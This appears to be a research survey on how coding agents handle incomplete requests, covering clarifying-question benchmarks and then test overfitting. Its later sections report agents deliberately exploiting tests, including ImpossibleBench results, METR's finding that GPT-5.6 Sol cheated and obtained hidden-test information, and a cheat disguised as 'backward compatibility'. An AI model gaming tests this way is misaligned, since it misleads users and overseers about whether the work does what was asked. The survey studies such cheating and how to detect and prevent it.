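*Ask or Assume?* (2026) changes the harness so that one agent looks for missing information and another writes the code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system resolved 69.4% of tasks on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

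A separate agent may help because it doesn't have to finish a patch and can concentrate on what is missing. But on the single problems used to test CONTRA, this method found only slightly more of the missing details than one model deciding alone.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The benchmarks above create gaps by deleting text. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses real requests unedited, and the agent has no user to ask. Its 163 tasks come from 31 Python and Java projects.

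In one task, the program OpenRefine wrongly removes spaces when it imports tab-separated files. The request omits the requirement that imports of comma-separated files stay the same. An agent that changes the import code shared by both formats could fix the reported bug but break comma-separated imports.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to reconstruct such unstated requirements from the repository, the developers' discussion and the accepted patch. They found an average of 4.5 per task and reviewed them by hand. They then tested three complete coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with six models each. The agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%.

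A language model identified where each failed run first went wrong. Depending on the combination, between 24.5% and 46.0% of all runs failed because the agent missed a requirement, which was the most common cause of failure for most combinations. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 46 of 50 failed runs. However, the model labeled each run only by its earliest mistake, so a missed requirement followed by a separate coding error counts only as a missed requirement.

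Some of these requirements aren't worth asking a user about. The agents were best at recovering the purpose of a change and worse at recovering naming conventions, code structure and the exact meaning of data. An agent can often learn these last three from the surrounding code, and many users wouldn't know the answers. Other unstated requirements may reflect a choice that only the project's developers could have explained. *SWE-RPG* doesn't separate these two kinds of requirement, so it can't show how many of the failures a question would have prevented.

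### Asking the wrong question

In Ambig-SWE, the weaker models often asked questions that did little to help. When a tool for copying documentation failed to handle properties, Llama asked whether there were known workarounds or temporary fixes. The simulated user didn't know. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details, which users might not know either.

Claude Sonnet 4 tended to explore the repository first, then ask what behaviour the user expected and exactly what had failed. Qwen 3 Coder started with questions and asked roughly 50% more of them, but got little more information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured the information gained by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of the task description's meaning. Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.179 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171. The measure is crude because it gives the same weight to useful and useless information.

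*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests question-asking separately from work on a repository. It uses three versions of each of 750 short programming problems. One omits the goal, another omits technical conditions, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one. A script answers the agent's questions. If the agent asks about the order of a list, for example, the script might reply that it should be descending.

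GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing conditions over a conversation, and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93.0%. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, recovered only 39.6%. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message and took an average of 1.49 turns for each condition it recovered. Claude Opus 4.1 took 1.90 turns, and Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.40. Qwen2.5-Coder often asked about one detail and asked about another only after getting an answer.

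The average number of turns is misleading for agents that recover few conditions, because it leaves out the conditions they never recover. Aider, for example, averaged 1.58 turns, almost as few as GPT5-Coder. Li, Wu and Chang therefore also report a combined score that gives no credit for missed conditions and less credit for those recovered late. GPT5-Coder scored 0.72 and Aider 0.29.

All eleven agents did much better on their first message in ClarEval, where their questions covered between 77% and 87% of the main points that needed clarifying. The ClarEval prompt encouraged agents to ask, and many of the gaps in its requests were hard to miss, which may explain why these results seem to contradict ClarifyCodeBench. GPT-4o succeeded on only 8.9% of tasks when it had to write code straight from the incomplete requests, compared with 89.0% once it had the missing information. The two benchmarks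 suggest that models can often think of a useful question once something makes them look for one.

They are less good at finding every gap. When a ClarifyCodeBench task lacked two details, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. How often models ask also depends on what is missing. Three of the five models tested without extended reasoning always asked about missing numerical precision, but no model asked about a missing comparison rule, such as how to break a tie, more than 12.5% of the time.

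### Building software for a client

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent results. Its 100 tasks come from commissions on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent is given an incomplete request and a folder of materials, which may include some basic code, and has to deliver the new software that the client wanted.

GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and has the complete requirements. A second copy of the model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent sees it. The agent can ask any number of questions, then must build the software without further help. A task counts as passed only if the software passes every acceptance test.

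The researchers also tested what each agent had understood. After the conversation with the client, they started a separate run from the same point and asked the agent roughly five questions per task about the requirements. These questions can't give the agent hints for its code, because they don't appear in the run that builds the software. The table gives both scores in percent.

| Model | Tasks passed | Score on questions about the requirements |
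|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 84.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 78.1 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 | 76.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 49 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 | 73.2 |

With 100 tasks, each pass rate has a margin of error of about nine points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra also helped write the tasks and tests, which may have given it an advantage.

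The researchers also tested two of the models without a client to answer questions, and both did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of tasks when it couldn't ask, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The corresponding figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking closed 62% of the gap between the first and last figures for Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

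Some of this gain probably came from details that had little to do with the client's wishes. The acceptance tests require the program to start in a particular way and use particular input and output formats. An agent that guesses a different format can fail even if its software does what the client wanted. The instructions told agents to ask about these details, so SWE-Clar measures how well agents ask when told to, not whether they would ask unprompted.

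### Getting the answer and not using it

Even after the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents sometimes got it wrong. This happened with 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the original request had left out, depending on the model. These small shares matter because an average task has about five requirements and one mistake is enough to fail it.

Agents also explained 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements correctly but wrote code that didn't meet them. The code met 86% to 91% of the requirements that an agent explained correctly. It still met 34% to 68% of those the agent explained wrongly, perhaps because the usual way of writing the software happened to be right.

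Luna failed 51 tasks after talking to the client and 25 when it had the complete requirements. About half of its failures after talking to the client therefore seem to come from information it didn't obtain or didn't understand, and the rest from the difficulty of building the software.

Ambig-SWE reports that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes searched the repository for the files it needed to change even after the user had told it which ones they were. It resolved 52% of the issues where it had this information and 55% of the others. The others may have been easier, but the unnecessary search still wasted steps.

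Agents also need programming skill to use the answers they get. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 learned about the same amount from their questions, but Sonnet resolved about 40% of the issues and Haiku about 27%. The form of the information may also matter a little. On ClarifyCodeBench, models given every missing detail as questions and answers still did slightly worse than models given the complete request.

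### Training agents to ask

Standard coding benchmarks reward an agent for passing tests and give it no one to ask, so an agent trained on such tasks gains nothing by asking questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that current training overemphasizes completing the task. They conclude that models need specific training to handle incomplete requests because prompts are unreliable.

One approach, ClarifyCoder (Fang et al.), fine-tunes a model on synthetic data to recognise ambiguous requests and ask about them instead of guessing. However, the model can learn only from the kinds of gap in its training data, and gaps made by deleting sentences in a synthetic dataset may be easier to spot than the details real users forget.

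Another is to reward questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer, as *Asking What Matters* does when it trains a model to ask about software issues. Both conditions are necessary. A question about which internal function to change may be relevant, but a user who has only seen the program crash can't answer it. The same user could say which operating system they use, but that doesn't help if the bug occurs on all of them.

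A question can also be judged by what happens later in the conversation. Suppose half of the users who ask for a list of customers in order want it sorted by name, and half by date. A program that sorts by name is right for half of them. Asking which order they want doesn't produce a program yet, so a person or model that rates only the next reply may prefer the guess. If the training process simulates both users' answers and tests the programs that follow, asking scores higher because it leads to a correct program each time. Training also needs to subtract something for the user's time, or the model would learn to ask even when 99% of users want the same order.

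### Plans and permissions

The article *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) relates this research to several features of OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. One is plan mode, in which the agent works out a plan before it changes any code, so the user can object early. But if the agent hasn't noticed a choice, the plan may not mention it, and the user has to spot what is missing.

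A team could also use AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, to tell it to ask when a request is unclear. In Ambig-SWE, the same wording made one model ask sensible questions, another ask about nearly everything, and a third ask nothing, so such an instruction is probably worth testing first with the model the team uses.

Codex also has approval modes, which control what the agent may do without permission. These serve a different purpose from clarifying questions. For example, a user may approve a command that deletes duplicate customer records without ever having said which copy of each record to keep.

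Agents that can ask questions don't always do so well. In the *CONTRA* experiments, Claude Code and OpenHands both asked about fewer of the missing details than CONTRA did with the same model.

### What simulated users leave out

In Ambig-SWE, ClarEval, ClarifyCodeBench and SWE-Clar, a script or a language model answers the agent's questions. These simulated users have the information that the researchers removed, reply at once, and never tire of answering. In SWE-Clar, a second model corrects the simulated user's replies. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. It is also told which files need changing, and someone reporting a bug often wouldn't know that.

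Even a low error rate in real clients' answers could matter a great deal on large tasks, because one wrong requirement is usually enough to fail a SWE-Clar task.

Li, Wang and colleagues looked at when real clients in the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar revealed requirements missing from their first request. On average, 69% of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation, measured by time. This supports asking early, but the other 31% came up later, some of them perhaps because the client had not thought of them before. The simulated client knows all the requirements at the start. When a real client had changed a requirement during the conversation, the researchers gave the simulated client only the final version.

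These conversations were also between people and concerned jobs worth thousands of dollars. Someone who asks a coding agent for a small change may be much less willing to answer several rounds of questions. None of the four benchmarks measures whether users would answer carefully, skip the questions or switch them off.

Simulated users can also be less helpful than real ones. If the original issue doesn't contain an error message, the simulated user in Ambig-SWE can only reply that it doesn't know, while a person could run the program again and copy the message. The client in SWE-Clar keeps its replies within the scope of the question, while a real client might mention something important that the agent hadn't thought to ask about.

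## Whether questions stop agents from fitting the tests instead of the intent

Coding agents often run tests and change the code until the tests pass. This can produce an overfitted program, which passes the tests but doesn't do what the user intended.

Suppose a user wants a program that keeps only the first copy of each value in a list, and the agent can see three tests: [3,1,3,2] gives [3,1,2], [1,1,2] gives [1,2], and [1,2,3] stays the same. The agent writes a program that deletes only later copies of the list's first value. It passes all three tests because none of the lists repeats any other value. But it leaves [1,2,2] unchanged, and the user wants [1,2].

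The agent could have ended up with this same program whether it believed the program was right or noticed the flaw and stopped because the tests passed.

Code revised to pass visible tests often overfits to them. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) started with 220 cases in which a model's code patch failed automatically generated tests. After revision, 22 patches passed those tests, but 14 of the 22 failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Some of the generated tests may have checked for the wrong behaviour, and a user could have rejected those tests.

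### Exploiting the tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures deliberate exploitation by making the tests contradict the request. One task is to count the numbers in a range that are divisible by 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones. For 10 to 20 the answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test requires 3. An agent could pass only by violating the request, which it had been told to prioritize over the tests.

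With one test output altered, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks built from SWE-bench Verified but only 2.9% of those built from short competition problems. On competition problems whose tests contradicted each other, its pass rate fell from 92% with a looser prompt to 1% with one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. A similar prompt change on the SWE-bench tasks lowered its pass rate only from 66% to 54%.

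Those models are from 2025, but the problem persists in newer ones. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in June that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

The cheating made it hard to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

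| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. It also notes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in ordinary use may differ.

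Clarifying questions wouldn't have helped in *ImpossibleBench*, where the requests already specified the right behaviour. A safeguard against exploiting the tests has to examine the program the agent submits.

### Asking about the submitted program

A system can do this by finding an alternative program that passes the same tests and asking the user about a distinguishing input for the two. In the example, the alternative could keep only the first copy of each value. The system shows the input [1,2,2], and the user chooses the output [1,2] over [1,2,2], which rules out the submitted program.

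This question concerns only what the program does, so it works whether the agent made a mistake or exploited the tests. Judging whether an agent cheated is harder. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in agents' transcripts, and the models caught 86–89% of cases on the competition problems but only 42–65% on the repository tasks. In one missed case, the agent had justified its code as "backward compatibility".

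For the question to work, the alternative program must not share the submitted program's fault, the system must find an input that exposes the fault, and the user must answer correctly. The agent must also not fit the new test as narrowly as it fit the old ones.

### Earlier work on program repair

Automated program repair tools take a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and search for a patch that makes every test pass. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017) point out in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* that the patch may still overfit the tests. In *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation*, Xin and Reiss (2017) describe a test that checked only whether a method finished without an error. One repair tool passed it by deleting the faulty statement.

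Xin and Reiss built DiffTGen to expose such patches by comparing the patched program with the original faulty one:

1. DiffTGen adds markers to the patched program at points that an input reaches only if the two programs would run different code.
2. EvoSuite searches for inputs that reach a marker.
3. DiffTGen runs both programs on these inputs and compares the results.
4. If the results differ, an oracle decides which is right, or supplies the right result if neither is. If the patched program is wrong, the input and the right result become a new test.

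In one example, a function that converts text to true or false crashed on "tru" instead of returning false. A patch stopped the crash but made the function return true for any three-character string ending in "es". DiffTGen found the input "@es", for which the original function had correctly returned false.

Xin and Reiss tested DiffTGen on 89 patches for real Java bugs. They judged 10 to be correct and the other 79 probably wrong. DiffTGen showed that 39 of the 79 were wrong and took about seven minutes per patch. The developers' corrected programs served as the oracle, so no person had to answer questions.

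When Xin and Reiss added the new tests and reran the repair tools, the tools ended with no patch for 36 of the 39 bugs and found a correct patch for only one. For most of the bugs, the tools couldn't have produced a correct patch anyway. A current coding agent can write a much wider range of programs, so a new test would probably lead it to a correct one more often.

*Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (Liang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) studied how developers could choose among patches from 13 repair tools. Its system, InPaFer, offers yes/no questions about the code, such as whether a method should change or whether a line should run during the failing test. Each answer removes the patches that conflict with it. With simulated correct answers, InPaFer removed every wrong patch for 42 of 88 bugs, some for 25 and none for 21. Removing them all took a median of 2.2 questions.

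Thirty students then tried to fix four bugs either by hand, with the patches alone, or with both the patches and InPaFer. The table shows how many of the ten students in each condition succeeded.

| Bug | By hand | Patches only | Patches and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct patch available | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2, correct patch available | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 3, no correct patch | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 4, no correct patch | 10 | 5 | 9 |

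Much of the gain over working by hand came from the first bug, where the patches helped almost as much without the questions. The fourth bug is better evidence that the questions help. Wrong patches seem to have misled people when shown without the questions, but with the questions people did nearly as well as by hand. However, these participants could read the code and write their own fix, which many users of coding agents can't do.

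Showing what each patch does may help more. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built iFix, which shows the values that different patches produce as they run. In a 28-person study, participants finished 33% faster with iFix than with an earlier interactive filtering tool.

Learn2Fix, the tool in *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (Böhme, Geethal and Pham, 2019), asks questions before the repair starts and needs only one failing input from the user. In the paper's example, a program classifies a triangle with sides 2, 2 and 2 as isosceles instead of equilateral. A patch could pass this test by calling a triangle equilateral whenever its first side is 2.

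Learn2Fix makes small changes to the failing input, producing triangles such as 3, 3, 3, and asks whether the program's output shows the bug there too. It uses the answers to learn a formula for when the bug occurs, and it mainly asks about inputs it predicts will fail. A repair tool then uses the answers as tests.

Böhme and colleagues tried this on 552 programs with numerical inputs and outputs. The table shows the share of separate validation tests that still failed after a repair.

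| Tests used for the repair | Average still failing | Median still failing |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| From 10 questions | 13.8% | 1.6% |
| From 20 questions | 10.1% | 0% |
| From 30 questions | 10.3% | 0% |

The repairs were better with 20 or 30 questions, but the tool repaired fewer programs, and those may have been the easier ones. The hand-written sets were also smaller, with a median of six tests. The answers to the questions and the right outputs for the repair came from a corrected version of each program. A real user would have to provide those outputs too, which takes more work than saying whether the bug is present.

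### When the alternative shares the fault

DiffTGen misses any fault that a patch doesn't change, because the original and patched programs then give the same wrong output. Two programs from the same language model can also be based on the same misreading of the request.

In the list example, suppose the alternative deletes later copies of the first value and also any value that directly follows an equal one. It differs from the submitted program on [1,2,2], and the user correctly chooses its output, [1,2]. But both programs leave [1,2,3,2] unchanged, when the user wants [1,2,3]. The system never asks about that list because the programs agree on it, so even after a correct answer it replaces the submitted program with one that is also overfitted.

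It might help to have a second model write the alternative program from the request alone. That program can't have been fitted to the tests, although the model may still misread the request.

### Finding an input that exposes the fault

Even with a suitable alternative, the search for an input can fail. DiffTGen found inputs that ran the changed code for 72 of the 89 patches, and inputs that produced different results for 61. Each patch changed only one statement, whereas an agent's change may span several files and need a particular database or sequence of actions to reveal the fault.

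InPaFer's search is narrower because its questions about how the code runs cover only tests that already fail. Liang and colleagues examined five of the bugs for which wrong patches remained and found that the patches behaved identically on the failing test, though a new input might have distinguished them.

Crude fitting to the tests may be easier to expose than an unintentional mistake. Almost any new input will reveal a program that works only on the visible tests, while a program that mishandles one rare case could pass thousands more tests. The system should run the comparison in an environment the agent can't alter, or the results may be unreliable too.

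### Keeping some approved tests hidden

Once the user has approved a new test, the agent can fit that test too. If it sees that [1,2,2] should give [1,2], it might add a rule that removes neighbouring copies and submit a program that fails on [1,2,3,2]. The TiCoder experiments also showed that putting approved tests in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the program passes them.

In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding all the tests from agents reduced cheating to almost zero but also lowered performance on the ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance, but some cheating continued.

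As a compromise, the system could show the agent some of the approved tests and keep the others for a final check. But hiding a test is unfair if it is the only evidence of what the user wants, such as 3526 → 15 for the user who wants the product of only the odd digits. To avoid this, the system could ask the user for two examples of each choice and show the agent one. In the list example, it would show [1,2,2] → [1,2] and hide [1,2,3,2] → [1,2,3], which would catch the program with the extra rule. This takes more of the user's time, but the second answer can also reveal a mistake in the first.

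Hidden tests become less useful if the agent can keep trying until it passes. If each wrong program has an independent 20% chance of passing the hidden tests, the chance that at least one of ten different wrong programs passes is 89%. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, overfitting remained high even when the model was told only whether it had passed the generated tests. A system could therefore use each hidden test for only one final check. If the program fails, the system would show the test to the agent and ask the user for a new one.

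The tests also have to stay hidden. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about tests that it wasn't supposed to see.

### Letting the agent stop

People make mistakes when they judge outputs, so a test the user approved may be wrong. When it is, the agent faces the same conflict as in *ImpossibleBench*, between a clear request and a test that contradicts it. If the agent makes the test pass, it builds the user's mistake into the program.

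Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option of ending a run by flagging an error in the task to a person. On the repository tasks with contradictory tests, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on 50% of these tasks, changed much less. The option reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly, so it seems worth offering, but developers would need to check that their own model uses it.

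Flagging helps when a test is wrong but not when one is missing. The program that deletes only later copies of the first value passes all three original tests, and those tests agree with the request, so an agent that hasn't noticed its mistake has nothing to flag. Many agents also fail to ask about incomplete requests. The system should therefore look for a distinguishing input whether or not the agent raises a problem.

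### What has been tested on agents

The *ImpossibleBench* experiments show that hiding tests makes language-model agents exploit them less, and that letting agents stop and flag a problem can also reduce exploitation in some models. Nobody replied to the flags, so the experiments don't show whether the agents would have written the right program after getting an answer. They also don't cover any model released in 2026.

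None of these studies tested whether asking a user about a distinguishing input catches overfitted programs written by current agents. The evidence for this comes from DiffTGen and Learn2Fix, which worked on much smaller changes or programs and used corrected programs instead of people to supply the answers. InPaFer helped people, but its questions were about code.

Researchers could study this directly by giving current agents real requests with only a few visible tests. For some submissions, the requester would answer a question about a distinguishing input. For others, the requester would supply the output for a randomly chosen input, and the rest would get no further test. The agent would then revise its program if necessary. Comparing the final programs on hidden tests would show whether distinguishing inputs help more than random ones.
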